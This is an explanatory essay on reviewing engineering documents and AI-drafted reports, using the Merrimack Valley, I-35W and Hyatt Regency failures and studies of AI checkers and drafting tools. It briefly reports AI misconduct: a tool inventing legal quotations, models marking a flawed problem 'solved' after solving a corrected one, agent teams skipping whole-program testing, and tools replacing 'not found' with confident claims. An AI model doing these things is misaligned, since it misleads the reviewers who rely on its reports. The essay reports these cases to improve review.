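A draft should give the document, section and revision that each number came from. If a beam calculation gives only "300 kN", the reviewer has to search for the source. If it adds "frame analysis report, end forces for beam 12, revision C", the reviewer can open the page in a minute and check the project's document list for a revision D.

A citation to a source that doesn't exist is easier to catch than a citation to a real source that doesn't support the statement. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a lawyer in Delaware who revised a court brief with an AI tool. The other side pointed out that the brief contained invented quotations and misdescribed the decisions it cited. The lawyer filed a corrected brief without the quotation marks, but the false descriptions remained. Someone who checked only that the cited decisions existed would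 have passed both versions.

The table sets out the questions a reviewer can ask about a source, starting with the cheapest to answer.

| Question | How to answer it | Where the source failed |
|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | Look it up in the project's document list or the publisher's index | The papers in Deloitte's Canadian report |
| Is it current? | Compare its revision or date with the latest one | Lutz's entry in BP's plan |
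| Does it support the statement? | Open the passage and read what surrounds it | The decisions in the Delaware brief |
| Does it apply here? | Find out which site, plant or material it covers | The wildlife list in BP's plan |
| Is it right? | Follow it to its own source, or recompute it | The shear forces from the Sleipner model |

Ordinary software can answer the first two questions for every reference if someone keeps the document list up to date. The others usually need a reader who knows the subject. As drafting tools begin to look up their own sources, invented references should become rarer, and reviewers will more often find a real source that does not support the statement.

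Opening every source cited in a large document takes too long. The reviewer should open all the sources behind figures that could do serious harm if wrong, and then a random sample of the rest. The reviewer has to draw the sample, because an originator may choose the sources that are easiest to find. If 5% of the references do not support their statements, a sample of 20 will contain at least one of them about 64% of the time, and a sample of 60 about 95% of the time. If 10% were faulty, a sample of 30 would still contain none of them about 4% of the time (0.9³⁰), so finding 30 good references doesn't rule out a fault rate a little under 10%, which would be nearly 40 faulty references in a document with 400.

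A wrong page number needs only a correction. If the tool invented a source or value, it has probably invented others, so the reviewer should stop sampling and return the draft for full tracing. The originator should then remove the unsupported statement and go back to the evidence before writing a new one, as Deloitte and the Delaware lawyer should have done.

### A drafting tool that links its sentences

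Software can produce these links while it writes. *From Data to Evidence*, a paper by Mandelli, Wang and O'Reara for the 2026 PSAM conference on safety assessment, describes such a tool from Idaho National Laboratory. They used it to draft the safety analysis report for a small research reactor at Idaho State University. The report has to follow an outline from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

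The tool splits the source documents into passages at their headings and attaches a record to each passage. The record holds the document's name, the page, the section, when the passage was loaded and a code calculated from its text. The code changes if anyone edits the passage. A separate register marks each document as current, superseded or general guidance, and the search gives priority to current documents.

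A template for each section of the report lists the topics it must cover and the systems that this reactor does not have. The tool searches by meaning and by keyword, and warns the team about topics with too little evidence before drafting begins. The language model receives only the passages that the search found. It is instructed to cite a passage for every factual claim and to insert the marker "information not available" where the passages do not cover a required topic.

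Afterwards, the software compares each sentence with the passages and flags any sentence that doesn't resemble any of them. It also looks for quantities whose values differ between sections. The team keeps two versions of the draft, one with all the citations for checking and one without them for reading.

The team loaded about 140 documents, and the tool produced a first draft of the 53 sections in about 90 minutes. Six sections were short statements that the reactor doesn't have the system the section covers. The model wrote the other 47, and 28 of those contained a total of 201 gap markers. The search for conflicting values found three conflicts. One was between two figures for the reactor's rated power, one of which came from a limit that a later amendment had replaced.

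The draft also contained errors. One section described the fuel as highly enriched uranium, although this reactor uses low-enriched uranium. Another left out the fuel's unusual composition, uranium oxide mixed into polyethylene. In both cases the search had returned the regulator's guidance for other types of reactor. The paper's summary reports four critical factual errors, but the text describes only these two. Three more sections contained long repetitions, and one failed because its evidence was too long for the model.

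The team changed the templates and settings, redrafted nine sections, and then reported no remaining unsupported claims. That result comes from the people who built the tool. The paper doesn't report how often a link led to a passage that supported the sentence, or compare the time taken with a human author's.

The gap markers are the more convincing result, because each one names a required topic and the team could assign someone to find the missing fact. The paper does not report how many gaps the tool failed to mark, though the missing fuel composition was apparently one of them.

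### What a link cannot show

The wrong fuel description shows the main limit of this method. Mandelli and colleagues built the tool so the model would write only from the documents it received, which included guidance from the regulator. A reviewer who followed the link could have found a genuine, current document that supported the sentence but covered a different kind of reactor. The link would have helped only a reviewer who asked which reactors the guidance covered. A draft can make this easier to check by quoting the source's statement of its scope beside the link.

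The check that compares sentences with passages has a similar weakness, because it measures how similar they are in subject and wording. If it had been run on the Idaho chapter, it would probably have passed the sentence with the wrong leak rate, which differed from the correct one by a single number. The search for conflicting values would catch this kind of error only if another section gave the right figure. It also compares values as text, so it reports 500 psi and 3.45 MPa as a conflict even though they are the same pressure.

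A link also can't show that the source is right. Many environmental reviews of drilling in the Gulf relied on MMS's own analyses of spill risk, and the commission noted that any errors in those analyses carried over into later reviews by other agencies. A reviewer who followed a figure back one step would have found a government document and might have stopped there. The trail for an important figure should end at a measurement, a repeatable calculation, or the design code itself.

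Some statements, such as "the outer bolts carry 99 kN", have no passage to link to because they come from a calculation. The calculation's inputs need links, and the reviewer has to recompute the result. Links also can't reveal a subject that the draft leaves out.

AI drafting adds a way for a guess to end up with a citation. Suppose a tool invents a ground stiffness in a report, and the firm files the report without anyone tracing the figure. A year later, another tool retrieves the report and cites it correctly, with page and revision. The citation leads to a real document that contains the figure. To prevent this, a firm should record which of its files contain untraced AI-drafted text and keep those files out of the tools' searches until someone has traced it.

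## Finding what the document leaves out

A reviewer can trace or recompute a figure only if it is on the page. In the Merrimack Valley in Massachusetts, several people approved a gas main replacement plan that left out one step, and the omission caused a night of fires and explosions.

### The gas main in the Merrimack Valley

Columbia Gas supplied homes in Lawrence, Andover and North Andover through low-pressure mains. Regulator stations cut the pressure from about 75 pounds per square inch to about 0.5. Homes on such a system have no regulators of their own, so they depend entirely on the stations to control the pressure. Each station had two regulators, the second as a backup. Each regulator measured the pressure in the main through a small pipe called a *sensing line* and let in more gas when the pressure fell.

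On 13 September 2018 a crew finished connecting a new plastic main and cut off the old cast-iron one. At a station half a mile away, the sensing lines for both regulators still ran to the old main. As the pressure in the old main dropped, both regulators opened fully and fed high-pressure gas into the system. The fires and explosions killed one person, sent 22 people to hospital and damaged 131 buildings, according to the NTSB's *Overpressurization of Natural Gas Distribution System, Explosions, and Fires in Merrimack Valley* (2019).

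The crew had followed its instructions exactly. Columbia Gas had prepared drawings and procedures for each planned activity, but none for moving the sensing lines. The crew had already made 12 connections from instructions in the same format, but this was the first job that also abandoned the old main.

The field engineer who planned the work had about a year's experience when he took on the project. The engineering and construction departments had to sign a *constructability review*, which is meant to catch conflicts, errors and omissions before work starts. They signed in March 2016, January 2017 and December 2017. The measurement and regulation department, which maintains the regulators and sensing lines, had the option to sign, but nobody from the department did.

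NTSB's *Natural Gas Distribution System Project Development and Review* (2018) records that the field engineer did not think the work affected the regulator department, and that he knew little about what would happen if the sensing lines stopped working. In a later affidavit, he recalled asking that department about the lines and concluding that engineering had nothing more to do. Either way, he decided whether anyone who understood the consequences would review the plan.

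Three managers above him approved the project too. They told investigators that their review did not cover each step.

Some people did know about the lines. The construction leader who signed all three reviews had emailed the regulator department in October 2016 to say that the crew would eventually move them. He still signed off twice more on a package that did not include that step. By 2018 almost all the project's staff had changed, and the knowledge was lost.

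Massachusetts exempted utilities from the rule that a licensed engineer must approve and stamp plans that affect public safety. Two of the managers were licensed, but neither stamped the plans or was in responsible charge. The NTSB argued that a review by every department, together with an engineer's seal, would probably have caught the omission. Less than two months later, Massachusetts ended the exemption for gas work that could endanger the public. In 2019 the NTSB asked the 34 states that still had an exemption to remove it.

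The evidence for involving every department is stronger than the evidence for requiring a licensed engineer's seal. The regulator department had diagrams of the sensing lines, but the drawings and digital maps that the field engineer used did not show them. A licensed engineer working from the same drawings could also have missed the lines, although one in responsible charge would at least have had to do more than the managers did.

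### The missing calculations for the I-35W bridge

The I-35W bridge in Minneapolis fell into the Mississippi on 1 August 2007, killing 13 people and injuring 145. Flat *gusset plates* held the members of its steel truss together at each joint. The NTSB's *Collapse of I-35W Highway Bridge* (2008) found that 24 of these plates were half an inch thick and should have been about an inch. The bridge's own weight overstressed parts of them from the day it opened. Later work made the bridge heavier, and on the day of the collapse it also carried construction materials.

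Sverdrup & Parcel designed the bridge in the 1960s, and the contract required checked calculations for every part. Investigators found checked calculations for the gusset plates in the floor trusses, which run crosswise under the road, and the method was correct. For the plates in the main trusses, they found only unchecked preliminary calculations. Those based the plate sizes on the force along the top and bottom of the truss and left out the shear from the diagonals, which was much larger at the worst joints.

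The NTSB inferred from missing papers that the firm had never made the full calculation. The inference is strong because plates at several joints were too thin, which a slip at one joint cannot explain. The firm also knew the method, since it had used it for the floor trusses and for a bridge in Venezuela.

Under the 1953 version of the firm's checking procedure, the checker marked the sheets in blue pencil, the designer marked any disagreement in green, and the checker then made sure that every green mark had been settled. The procedure had no step for finding out whether a sheet was missing. The man who drew the joints, a trainee at the time, told investigators he had assumed that someone more senior, most likely the checker, worked out the final thickness. The checker's timesheets suggested that he had done only preliminary work on the bridge.

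Minnesota's reviewers did not check gusset plates, and state and federal authorities relied on a licensed engineer's stamp as proof that the calculations were complete. Federal engineers did look at a typical joint and objected to its lopsided rivet pattern, which the designers then changed. The rivet pattern was visible on the drawing, but a drawing does not show whether a calculation is missing, and a plate that is too thin looks much like one that is thick enough.

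Engineers later calculated twice how much traffic the bridge could carry. Both times they also left out the gusset plates, because the profession assumed that joints were stronger than the members they connect. The usual software left out the plates too. Photographs from 1999 and 2003 show that some of the plates had bowed. An inspector had noticed the bowing but did not report it because he thought it dated from construction.

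Ten of the 14 state transport departments surveyed by the NTSB said they had approved bridge designs that later turned out to be deficient. One state had to demolish and rebuild a highway ramp because the first review had overlooked that part of the project.

### Why careful reading does not help

A checker who goes line by line can fail to notice that a whole calculation is missing. Suppose a design needs 40 calculations and the file contains 38, all correct. A checker who goes through those 38 perfectly will find no errors and approve the design. Working more slowly would improve the check of the 38 but would not reveal the other two.

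Readers tend to judge whether a document is complete by how it looks, so a familiar layout makes gaps harder to notice. The gas crew's instructions had numbered items that matched the drawing, like the 12 earlier sets. The I-35W file contained gusset plate calculations, but for different plates. Most of the doctors who edited AI-drafted replies did not notice that a warning about a blood clot was missing.

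### Listing what should be there

Before opening any draft, whether written by a person or by AI, the reviewer should list the subjects it has to cover, as in the reading procedure. For a large design, the list can be a grid with a row for every part on the drawings and a column for every check the design code requires. The reviewer then opens the file and writes in each cell where the calculation is. The code of the time required designers to consider "shear, direct stress, and flexure" (bending) in the I-35W plates. In such a grid, the row for the main truss plates would have had no checked calculation in any cell.

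Ready-made checklists are less reliable. *An Experimental Comparison of Reading Techniques for Defect Detection* (Laitenberger, Atkinson and colleagues, 1999) points out that people usually build them from past errors, so readers overlook kinds of error that nobody has found before. The NTSB knew of no earlier highway bridge collapse caused by badly designed gusset plates, so a checklist based on past collapses would probably have left out gusset plate design.

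Past accidents are still worth including. In El Paso in 1977, a gas company replacing a cast-iron main isolated the section that held the sensing lines, and the regulators opened just as they did in Massachusetts.

### Working from hazards and connections

A reviewer can also start from the worst thing that could happen and work backwards. In the gas project, the worst outcome was high-pressure gas reaching people's homes. The regulators prevent that, but they need a pressure signal from a main in use, and abandoning the old main could cut off the signal. A reviewer who followed this reasoning would have asked where the sensing lines ran, without already knowing that they ran to the old main.

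In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, a team lists every component, the ways each can fail, what would happen next and what would prevent it. For example, a sensing line can lose its connection to the main in use, which makes its regulator open fully. The second regulator is meant to protect against that, but its sensing line ran to the same main, so both would fail together. The NTSB concluded that such an analysis would have identified the danger. That is easier to conclude in hindsight, because the analysis covers only the components that someone lists. The engineer's drawings did not show the sensing lines, so the team would have needed someone from the regulator department.

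The boundary of the work is another good place to look, because gaps often occur where one group's job meets another's. After a crew in Kentucky nearly hit a sensing line in 2014, Columbia Gas's parent company, NiSource, required crews to consult the regulator department before digging within 25 feet of a station. Its notice warned that cutting off the flow through a line was as dangerous as breaking it. But the work in Lawrence was more than 2,000 feet from the station, so the rule did not apply.

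A better rule would be based on what is connected to the work, regardless of distance. The originator would list everything attached to the parts that the work removes, isolates or loads more heavily, and who looks after each attached thing. Each of those people would then review the plan or state in writing why it does not affect them. The originator should not be able to decide this for them, as the field engineer could.

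### Giving each reader a role

Reviewers can also read the document as the people who will use it. Laitenberger and colleagues tested this approach with 18 practitioners, mostly programmers, on a training course. The participants reviewed two software designs, each about 20 pages of diagrams and text. The design for a web quiz had 21 known errors, and the one for a shop's sales system had 19. Each of the six teams of three checked one design with a checklist and the other by reading it in the roles of its users. Half the teams used the roles first.

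With the checklist, all three members of a team answered the same questions, while with roles each had a different task. The designer compared the design with the earlier analysis of what the system should do. The tester made up test cases and worked through each operation by hand. The implementer checked whether the design contained everything needed to write the program.

Teams found 58% of the errors with roles and 43% with the checklist, or about 12 errors out of 20 compared with 9. The 41% improvement usually cited is the average of the six teams' individual gains. Readers spent 56 minutes per error found with roles and 132 minutes with the checklist.

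The result is consistent with readers sharing fewer blind spots when each has a different task, as these readers did. The tasks also required them to make something from the document, such as a test case, and a reader who can't finish a test case because a value is missing has found an omission.

The exact figure probably does not carry over to engineering. The study was small, the participants had never inspected a document before, and two of the researchers had earlier written guidelines for role-based reading of such designs. The percentages also combine missing items with wrong and inconsistent ones, so they do not measure how well roles help reviewers find omissions. Even the teams with roles missed 42% of the errors. Another experiment, with 60 professional developers, also favoured roles over checklists, but some student experiments with other guided reading methods found no advantage.

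For engineering documents, the roles might look like this.

| Role | What the reader makes from the draft | A question it raises |
|---|---|---|
| Builder | The order of work, step by step | What is still attached to this pipe when I cut it off? |
| Operator | The settings and readings for each stage | How do I control the pressure while the work is half done? |
| Maintainer | A list of parts to inspect, with limits for each | How much can this plate bend before I must report it? |
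| Future designer | A list of the weakest parts and their strength | What fails first if the owner adds weight? |

The builder or the operator might well have found the missing step in the gas project. Neither would have helped much with the I-35W design, because the drawings gave the thickness of every plate, which is all a builder needs. The future designer would have needed the strength of the plates and found no calculation for it. A client should therefore choose roles that suit the document, and still make the list of parts and checks.

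### Restoring the blank in an AI draft

Suppose an AI tool had written the gas work plan from a template with the heading "Pressure control during the work", which Columbia Gas's own forms lacked. The tool would have searched the digital maps and drawings, which did not show the sensing lines, and might have written, "Existing regulator stations will maintain system pressure throughout." Such plans often contain a sentence like this, and it would have been wrong only because this job cut off the old main. If the tool had left the section blank, someone might have called the regulator department.

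A firm can restore that signal by requiring a list of unknowns and assumptions with every AI draft. A general request for assumptions is likely to produce harmless ones, so the reviewer should supply the topics from the list made before opening the draft. For each topic, the tool must identify where the draft covers it, explain why it does not apply, mark it as an assumption, or write "not found". The gap markers in the Idaho reactor draft met part of this requirement. The list for the gas project might have included these entries.

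| Topic | Entry | Who can settle it | If the entry is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything attached to the old main | Service lines and side branches on the digital map; other connections not found | Regulator department | The work cuts off something still in use |
| Pressure control while the crew abandons the old main | Assumed: stations work as usual | Regulator department | High-pressure gas reaches homes |
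| Change in normal operating pressure | Does not apply: old and new mains run at the same pressure | Field engineer | Pipes or appliances get the wrong pressure |

With the first two entries, the plan would have gone to the department that nobody had asked. The last column lets the reviewer start with the entries that could do the most harm, which matters because a tool can easily produce fifty trivial ones.

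The list of missing information works only if people are allowed to leave entries open. An originator in a hurry can ask the AI tool to tidy up the list, and the tool may replace "not found" with a confident statement. Only the person named for an entry should close it, and they should record the source that settled it. A reviewer who receives an empty list for a complicated job should return the draft.

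AI can also help find information that a document leaves out. Records of the sensing lines existed, but they were spread across several sets of paper files, old maps and a database. If the company had scanned them all, an AI tool could have searched them for anything connected to the old main. Searching records is a better use of AI than asking it whether a finished plan is complete, because AI judges are also weak at noticing omissions.

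## Using AI as a checker

Despite that weakness, AI checking can be useful, and it is cheap enough that a firm could run it on every draft. In a benchmark by Litvak (2026), *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the best system reviewed a research paper for about 30 cents and found 71 of 100 planted errors.

### A hundred planted errors

Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten published psychology papers. Some were false statements, and others were deletions, such as the sentence explaining how the researchers calculated their main measure. Litvak then gave the papers to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and to two commercial reviewing tools.

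OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found the most errors, and Reviewer3, a commercial tool, found the fewest, with 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked whether the researchers had left anything out, but no system did.

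Combining different systems helped a lot, while running the same model three times found nothing new. But the different systems also tended to miss the same errors. If the eleven systems on Litvak's leaderboard had missed errors independently, the chance of all of them missing a given error would have been about 1 in 6,500, and together they would almost certainly have found all 100.

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it found. Some of the other comments may be wrong and some may describe real weaknesses in the original papers, but nobody checked. Together, the eleven systems made more than 3,600 comments, or about 360 per paper, many of them presumably duplicates. An engineer would have to sort through that many comments to benefit from the 93.

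Litvak also does not know how closely the planted errors resemble the ones authors really make. An AI model decided which comments matched which errors, and Litvak spot-checked its decisions. The tests date from March to June 2026, so current models may find more errors.

### Why AI checkers miss what is absent

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models detect omissions and other errors in medical notes. Many doctors now use AI to write up their consultations, and a second model, called a judge, compares the note with a transcript. Fox and colleagues, who use such a judge in their own product, tested judges on 495 pairs of notes. One note in each pair was complete. The other was the same note with one error, which was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered statement in 202.

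A working judge should give the faulty note in each pair the lower score. Counting a tie as half, eight versions of the judge did so for 79% to 94% of the pairs with added or altered statements. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, and random guessing would give 50%.

In practice, a judge sees only one note and has no complete version to compare it with. Of the versions of the judge that raised few false alarms, the best flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete notes, a difference that could be due to chance.

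A model can compare a wrong statement with the transcript, but when asked "Is anything missing?" it has no specific piece of text to compare. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models found deletions much more easily when researchers marked each gap. A reviewer can't mark the gaps without already knowing where they are.

They tried five kinds of remedy. The first three rows of the table build on one another. The fourth starts from a different judge, and the fifth starts from the third row's final judge, on a smaller set of notes.

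| Remedy | Notes with an omission that the judge flagged | Complete notes that the judge flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about completeness as well as accuracy | 9.6% before, 40.3% after | 8.9% before, 31.8% after |
| Ask for a score from 0 to 10 instead of yes or no | 40.3% before, 4.7% after | 31.8% before, 5.7% after |
| Ask eight times and combine the scores | 4.7% before, 8.3% after | 5.7% before, 6.5% after |
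| Add an instruction to report omissions | 13.1% before, 25.6% after | 12.1% both times |
| Let software rewrite the prompt by trial and error | 13.0% before, 8.4% after | 6.4% both times |

The first two remedies mostly changed how readily the judge flagged notes, whether or not they were complete. The instruction to report omissions was a real improvement, but the judge still flagged one complete note in eight. The choice of model also matters. A Google model, given one of the prompts that had failed with the main judge, flagged about 20% of the notes with an omission and at most 4% of the complete ones.

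Detection improved most when Fox and colleagues changed the task. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks the note for each fact separately. This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the complete ones. In the second method, a single prompt tells the model to do both steps, with time to reason. This flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the complete ones. The first method also names the missing fact, while the second gives only a score.

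When the note still mentioned the missing fact under another heading, the single prompt caught 4 of 57 omissions and the other method caught none. The engineering equivalent is a report whose summary mentions a check on the twisted bolts, although the calculation is not in the file.

Listing what a document should contain is also the best way for a person to find omissions. But the medical judge had a transcript that contained everything the note had to cover, whereas an engineering document has no transcript. In the gas project, a model that made its list from the field engineer's maps would also have left out the sensing lines.

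People also miss omissions. The doctors who edited AI-drafted replies missed most of the omissions, but Fox and colleagues point out that they missed other errors about as often, so human reviewers don't seem to be especially bad at finding omissions.

### What 45 scientists made of AI reviews

An AI reviewer's criticisms can also be wrong. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and the rest from three AI models, which could also read the papers' data and code.

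The scientists judged 92% of the criticisms from each paper's best human reviewer to be correct, compared with 82% to 86% of those from the AI models. But the AI models' correct criticisms were more often important. 60% of the criticisms from GPT-5.2 were correct, important and well supported, compared with 48% for the best human reviewer.

Those percentages cover only the criticisms a reviewer made, not the problems it missed. Kim and colleagues later tested how many of the human reviewers' good criticisms twelve models also raised, and the best model raised 39%. Human reviewers also overlapped little, and one typically raised only about a quarter of another's points.

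The scientists' comments on the AI reviews revealed 16 recurring weaknesses. The most common was failing to account for what a field accepts as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing details that research groups at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep internal. The AI reviewers also often made excessive demands. An AI engineering checker with the same weaknesses might flag the absence of an analysis that the design code does not require, and the engineer would spend time explaining why it isn't needed.

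In 37 comments, the scientists complained that the AI had said something was missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised a study of air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, although the paper gave an equation to correct for it. Kim and colleagues blame the length of the material. When a model has more text than it can hold, it works from its own summary and loses details. An AI checker could make the same error on a safety analysis with hundreds of pages of appendices, so when it reports an omission, it should also list the sections it searched.

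The AI reviewers were best at laborious checks that people tend to skip, such as reading the code behind a result, testing statistical assumptions and comparing one section with another. One scientist admitted rarely reading the code because it takes so long.

### When the checker makes the author's mistake

A checking model may share the drafting model's mistakes because both were trained on similar text or given the same project files, and two firms' AI tools can share mistakes for the same reasons. Several studies have measured how often different models make the same mistake.

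Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on how often two of them accept the same false statement. It depends on each model's error rate, *p*₁ and *p*₂, and on the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated:

share of false statements that both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

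Suppose a drafting model and a checking model each accept 20% of false statements. If their errors were unrelated, 4% of false statements would get past both. With a correlation of 0.36, the average that Gorbett and colleagues found within a model family by one of their methods, 9.8% get past both. With a checker from another family, the correlation falls to 0.26 and 8.2% get past both. If the models come from the same family but each accepts only 15% of false statements, 6.8% get past both.

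Measurements show little benefit from using a checker from a different model family. The share of false statements that both models accepted fell from 9.8% to 8.9% by one method and rose slightly by another. In the worst case, 37% of the statements that two models both accepted were false. A firm should still prefer a checker from another developer, but the checker's accuracy matters more.

Larger panels have the same problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven developers judge how pairs of sentences relate, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so their nine votes were worth

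9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

When all nine AI judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. People also disagree about some of the sentence pairs, but the same measure gave 4 to 6 votes for human judges.

The pattern holds in other subjects. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of about 0.77 between the errors of three older models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. For everyday calculations, *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) found correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.65 among five models in which questions they got right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike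 among models from the same developer and among more accurate models, so the problem may grow as models improve.

Accuracy depends heavily on how a firm combines the models' answers. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4%. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, just as it would discard an error that only one system found in Litvak's test. When two AI checkers disagree about a bolt force, the reviewer should work out which is right instead of asking a third.

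### Drawings and calculations

Current models read engineering drawings well. *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on questions about real bridge and tunnel drawings, and the best scored over 93%. The models also had to redraw a sheet after a change, such as widening a slab from 325 to 350 cm, which alters the number and length of the reinforcing bars. The best model scored 48% on the values that had to change. An AI checker may therefore read every figure on a revised drawing correctly and still not notice that one should have changed.

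*AEC-Bench* (2026) is the closest test to a real drawing review. Experts planted defects in construction drawings, such as wrong labels, broken cross-references and swapped values in specifications. These are errors in what is on the sheet, the kind that the medical judges found most easily.

A checker should also reject a calculation whose starting data are impossible. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, gave 14 models 30 mechanics problems that each contained one impossible value or assumption. In one problem, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not pull it down. The loads should lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but the problem includes a gauge reading that shows the end moving down.

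Three models, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected all 30 flawed problems. Three other recent models together missed 12 out of 90. In 11 of those 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw but then solved a corrected version of the problem and marked the original "solved". Software that read only the status would have passed all 11.

Yang and Wang then offered "flawed" as a possible status and asked the model to name the defect. Claude Opus 5 rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12 with the usual form, but three of the four models they retested solved fewer of the valid problems. Opus 5 had rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in earlier runs with the usual form, so a firm that tests an AI checker once can't rely on the result for long. The models had no calculation software, which they would normally have in an engineering office.

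A conventional program is better than an AI model for the arithmetic. *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework for code-compliant structural design* (2026) describes a system that combines AI agents with a calculation program. The program's results were within 1% of textbook solutions for simple beams and within about 3% of independent models for trusses and frames. This accuracy helps only if someone asks for the right calculation, such as one that includes the twist on the bolts.

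### Teams of AI agents

Some tools divide a job among several AI agents and have them review one another's work, as the Idaho laboratory's first drafting tool did. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues found in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) that such teams can be less careful than a single agent.

In the main experiment, AI agents wrote software to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch nearly every case and keep costs low, but it could not do both. In some runs one agent worked alone, and in others a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents. The share of sepsis cases caught was on average 24 percentage points lower with the teams' software than with the single agents' software. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the gap was about 59 points, although that model had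 the smallest gap on a second task.

The teams were less likely to test the whole program, less likely to discover that it missed patients, and less likely to fix the problem when they did discover it. These three differences accounted for 84% of the gap. Each agent kept to its own part, much as the Columbia Gas managers approved the project without reviewing each step. Psychologists call this *diffusion of responsibility*, the drop in each person's effort when several people share a duty.

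Having the agents review one another did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems in the whole system. Giving them a group chat did not reliably help either. Naming one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program, raised the share of caught cases by 26 percentage points. A safety specification written by the manager before dividing the work raised it by 15 points, and using both raised it by 32. The specification probably made each agent more cautious, but it did not make the agents test more.

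The experiment tested writing software rather than checking documents, and it used only Anthropic's models. On the second task, a news recommender, the three behaviours explained less of the gap. But naming a lead takes almost no effort. A firm that uses several agents to check a document should make one responsible for the whole document, with the power to reopen any part, and give all of them a written statement of what the document must show.

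### Dividing the work

The evidence suggests a division like this one.

| Part of the check | Who should do it | What the others contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing figures, part numbers and revisions across documents | AI | A person opens both pages for each mismatch and for a sample of the matches |
| Repeating calculations and adding up loads | A conventional program | AI can write the program, and a person chooses the method and the inputs |
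| Deciding what the document has to cover | A person | AI suggests additions after the person has finished the list |
| Finding each listed subject in the document | AI, one subject at a time | A person reads each passage and looks for the subjects that AI did not find |
| Deciding whether an assumption fits this site | A person who knows the site | AI collects the assumptions and their sources |

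AI comments can also lead reviewers to search less themselves. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software reviewers with AI help reported a larger number of minor problems but no increase in serious ones.

A report of no problems from an AI checker is a poor reason to shorten the search for omissions. Suppose that 30 of every 100 drafts lack something important, and that the checker performs as well as the better of Fox and colleagues' two methods. It flags 11 of the 30 incomplete drafts and 4 of the 70 complete ones. Of the 85 drafts it does not flag, 19 are incomplete, so a clean report lowers the risk of an important omission only from 30% to 22%. With the ordinary judge, which flagged 8.3% of incomplete drafts and 6.5% of complete ones, the risk stays at about 30%.

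Before opening the AI's report, the reviewer should finish listing what the document must cover. They should then spend the same amount of time looking for gaps whether the report has no comments or forty.

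## Reviewing changes made after approval

A check applies to one version of a document, so a later change can invalidate it. At the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, the drawing that showed a small change to some steel rods carried the structural engineer's review stamp.

### The rods at the Hyatt Regency

Three walkways crossed the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, at the second, third and fourth floors. The second-floor walkway hung directly below the fourth-floor one, and the third-floor walkway hung separately to one side. On 17 July 1981, during a dance contest, the fourth-floor walkway fell onto the second-floor one and both fell onto the crowd. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated at the mayor's request. Its report, *Investigation of the Kansas City Hyatt Regency Walkways Collapse* (1982), gives the death toll as 113, but the figure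 usually given today is 114.

Three steel cross beams held up each walkway between its ends, and each cross beam hung from two rods, one near each end of the beam. The beams were hollow boxes made of two 8-inch channels welded together edge to edge. Each rod passed through holes in the top and bottom of the box, and a nut and washer underneath held the beam up.

On the drawings that the city approved, each rod ran from the roof through the fourth-floor beam to the second-floor beam. That is awkward to make, because a 45-foot rod needs a long stretch of thread to get a nut to its middle. In its shop drawings, the detailed drawings its workers use to cut and drill the steel, the steel fabricator replaced each long rod with two shorter ones. One ran from the roof to the fourth-floor beam, and the other ran from that beam, four inches further in, down to the second-floor beam. The shop drawings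 date from January and February 1979 and carry the stamps of the contractor, the structural engineer and the architect.

### Why the load doubled

The Bureau put the weight of one span of the upper walkway at about 16,500 pounds, as a designer would have estimated it. The design also had to allow for a crowd weighing 100 pounds per square foot, which adds 24,100 pounds. The total is 40,600 pounds, or 40.6 kips. Each cross beam carries half of the span on either side of it, which again makes 40.6 kips, and its two rods share that equally:

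40.6 ÷ 2 = 20.3 kips at each end of the beam.

The lower walkway weighs almost the same. With one long rod, the nuts under the second-floor and fourth-floor beams each transfer 20.3 kips to the rod. Above the fourth floor the rod carries both loads, but each nut, and each beam end resting on a nut, carries only one.

With two rods, the lower rod pulls down on the fourth-floor beam instead of on the roof. The nut under the end of that beam then has to hold up both walkways:

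20.3 + 20.3 ≈ 40.7 kips, in the Bureau's figures.

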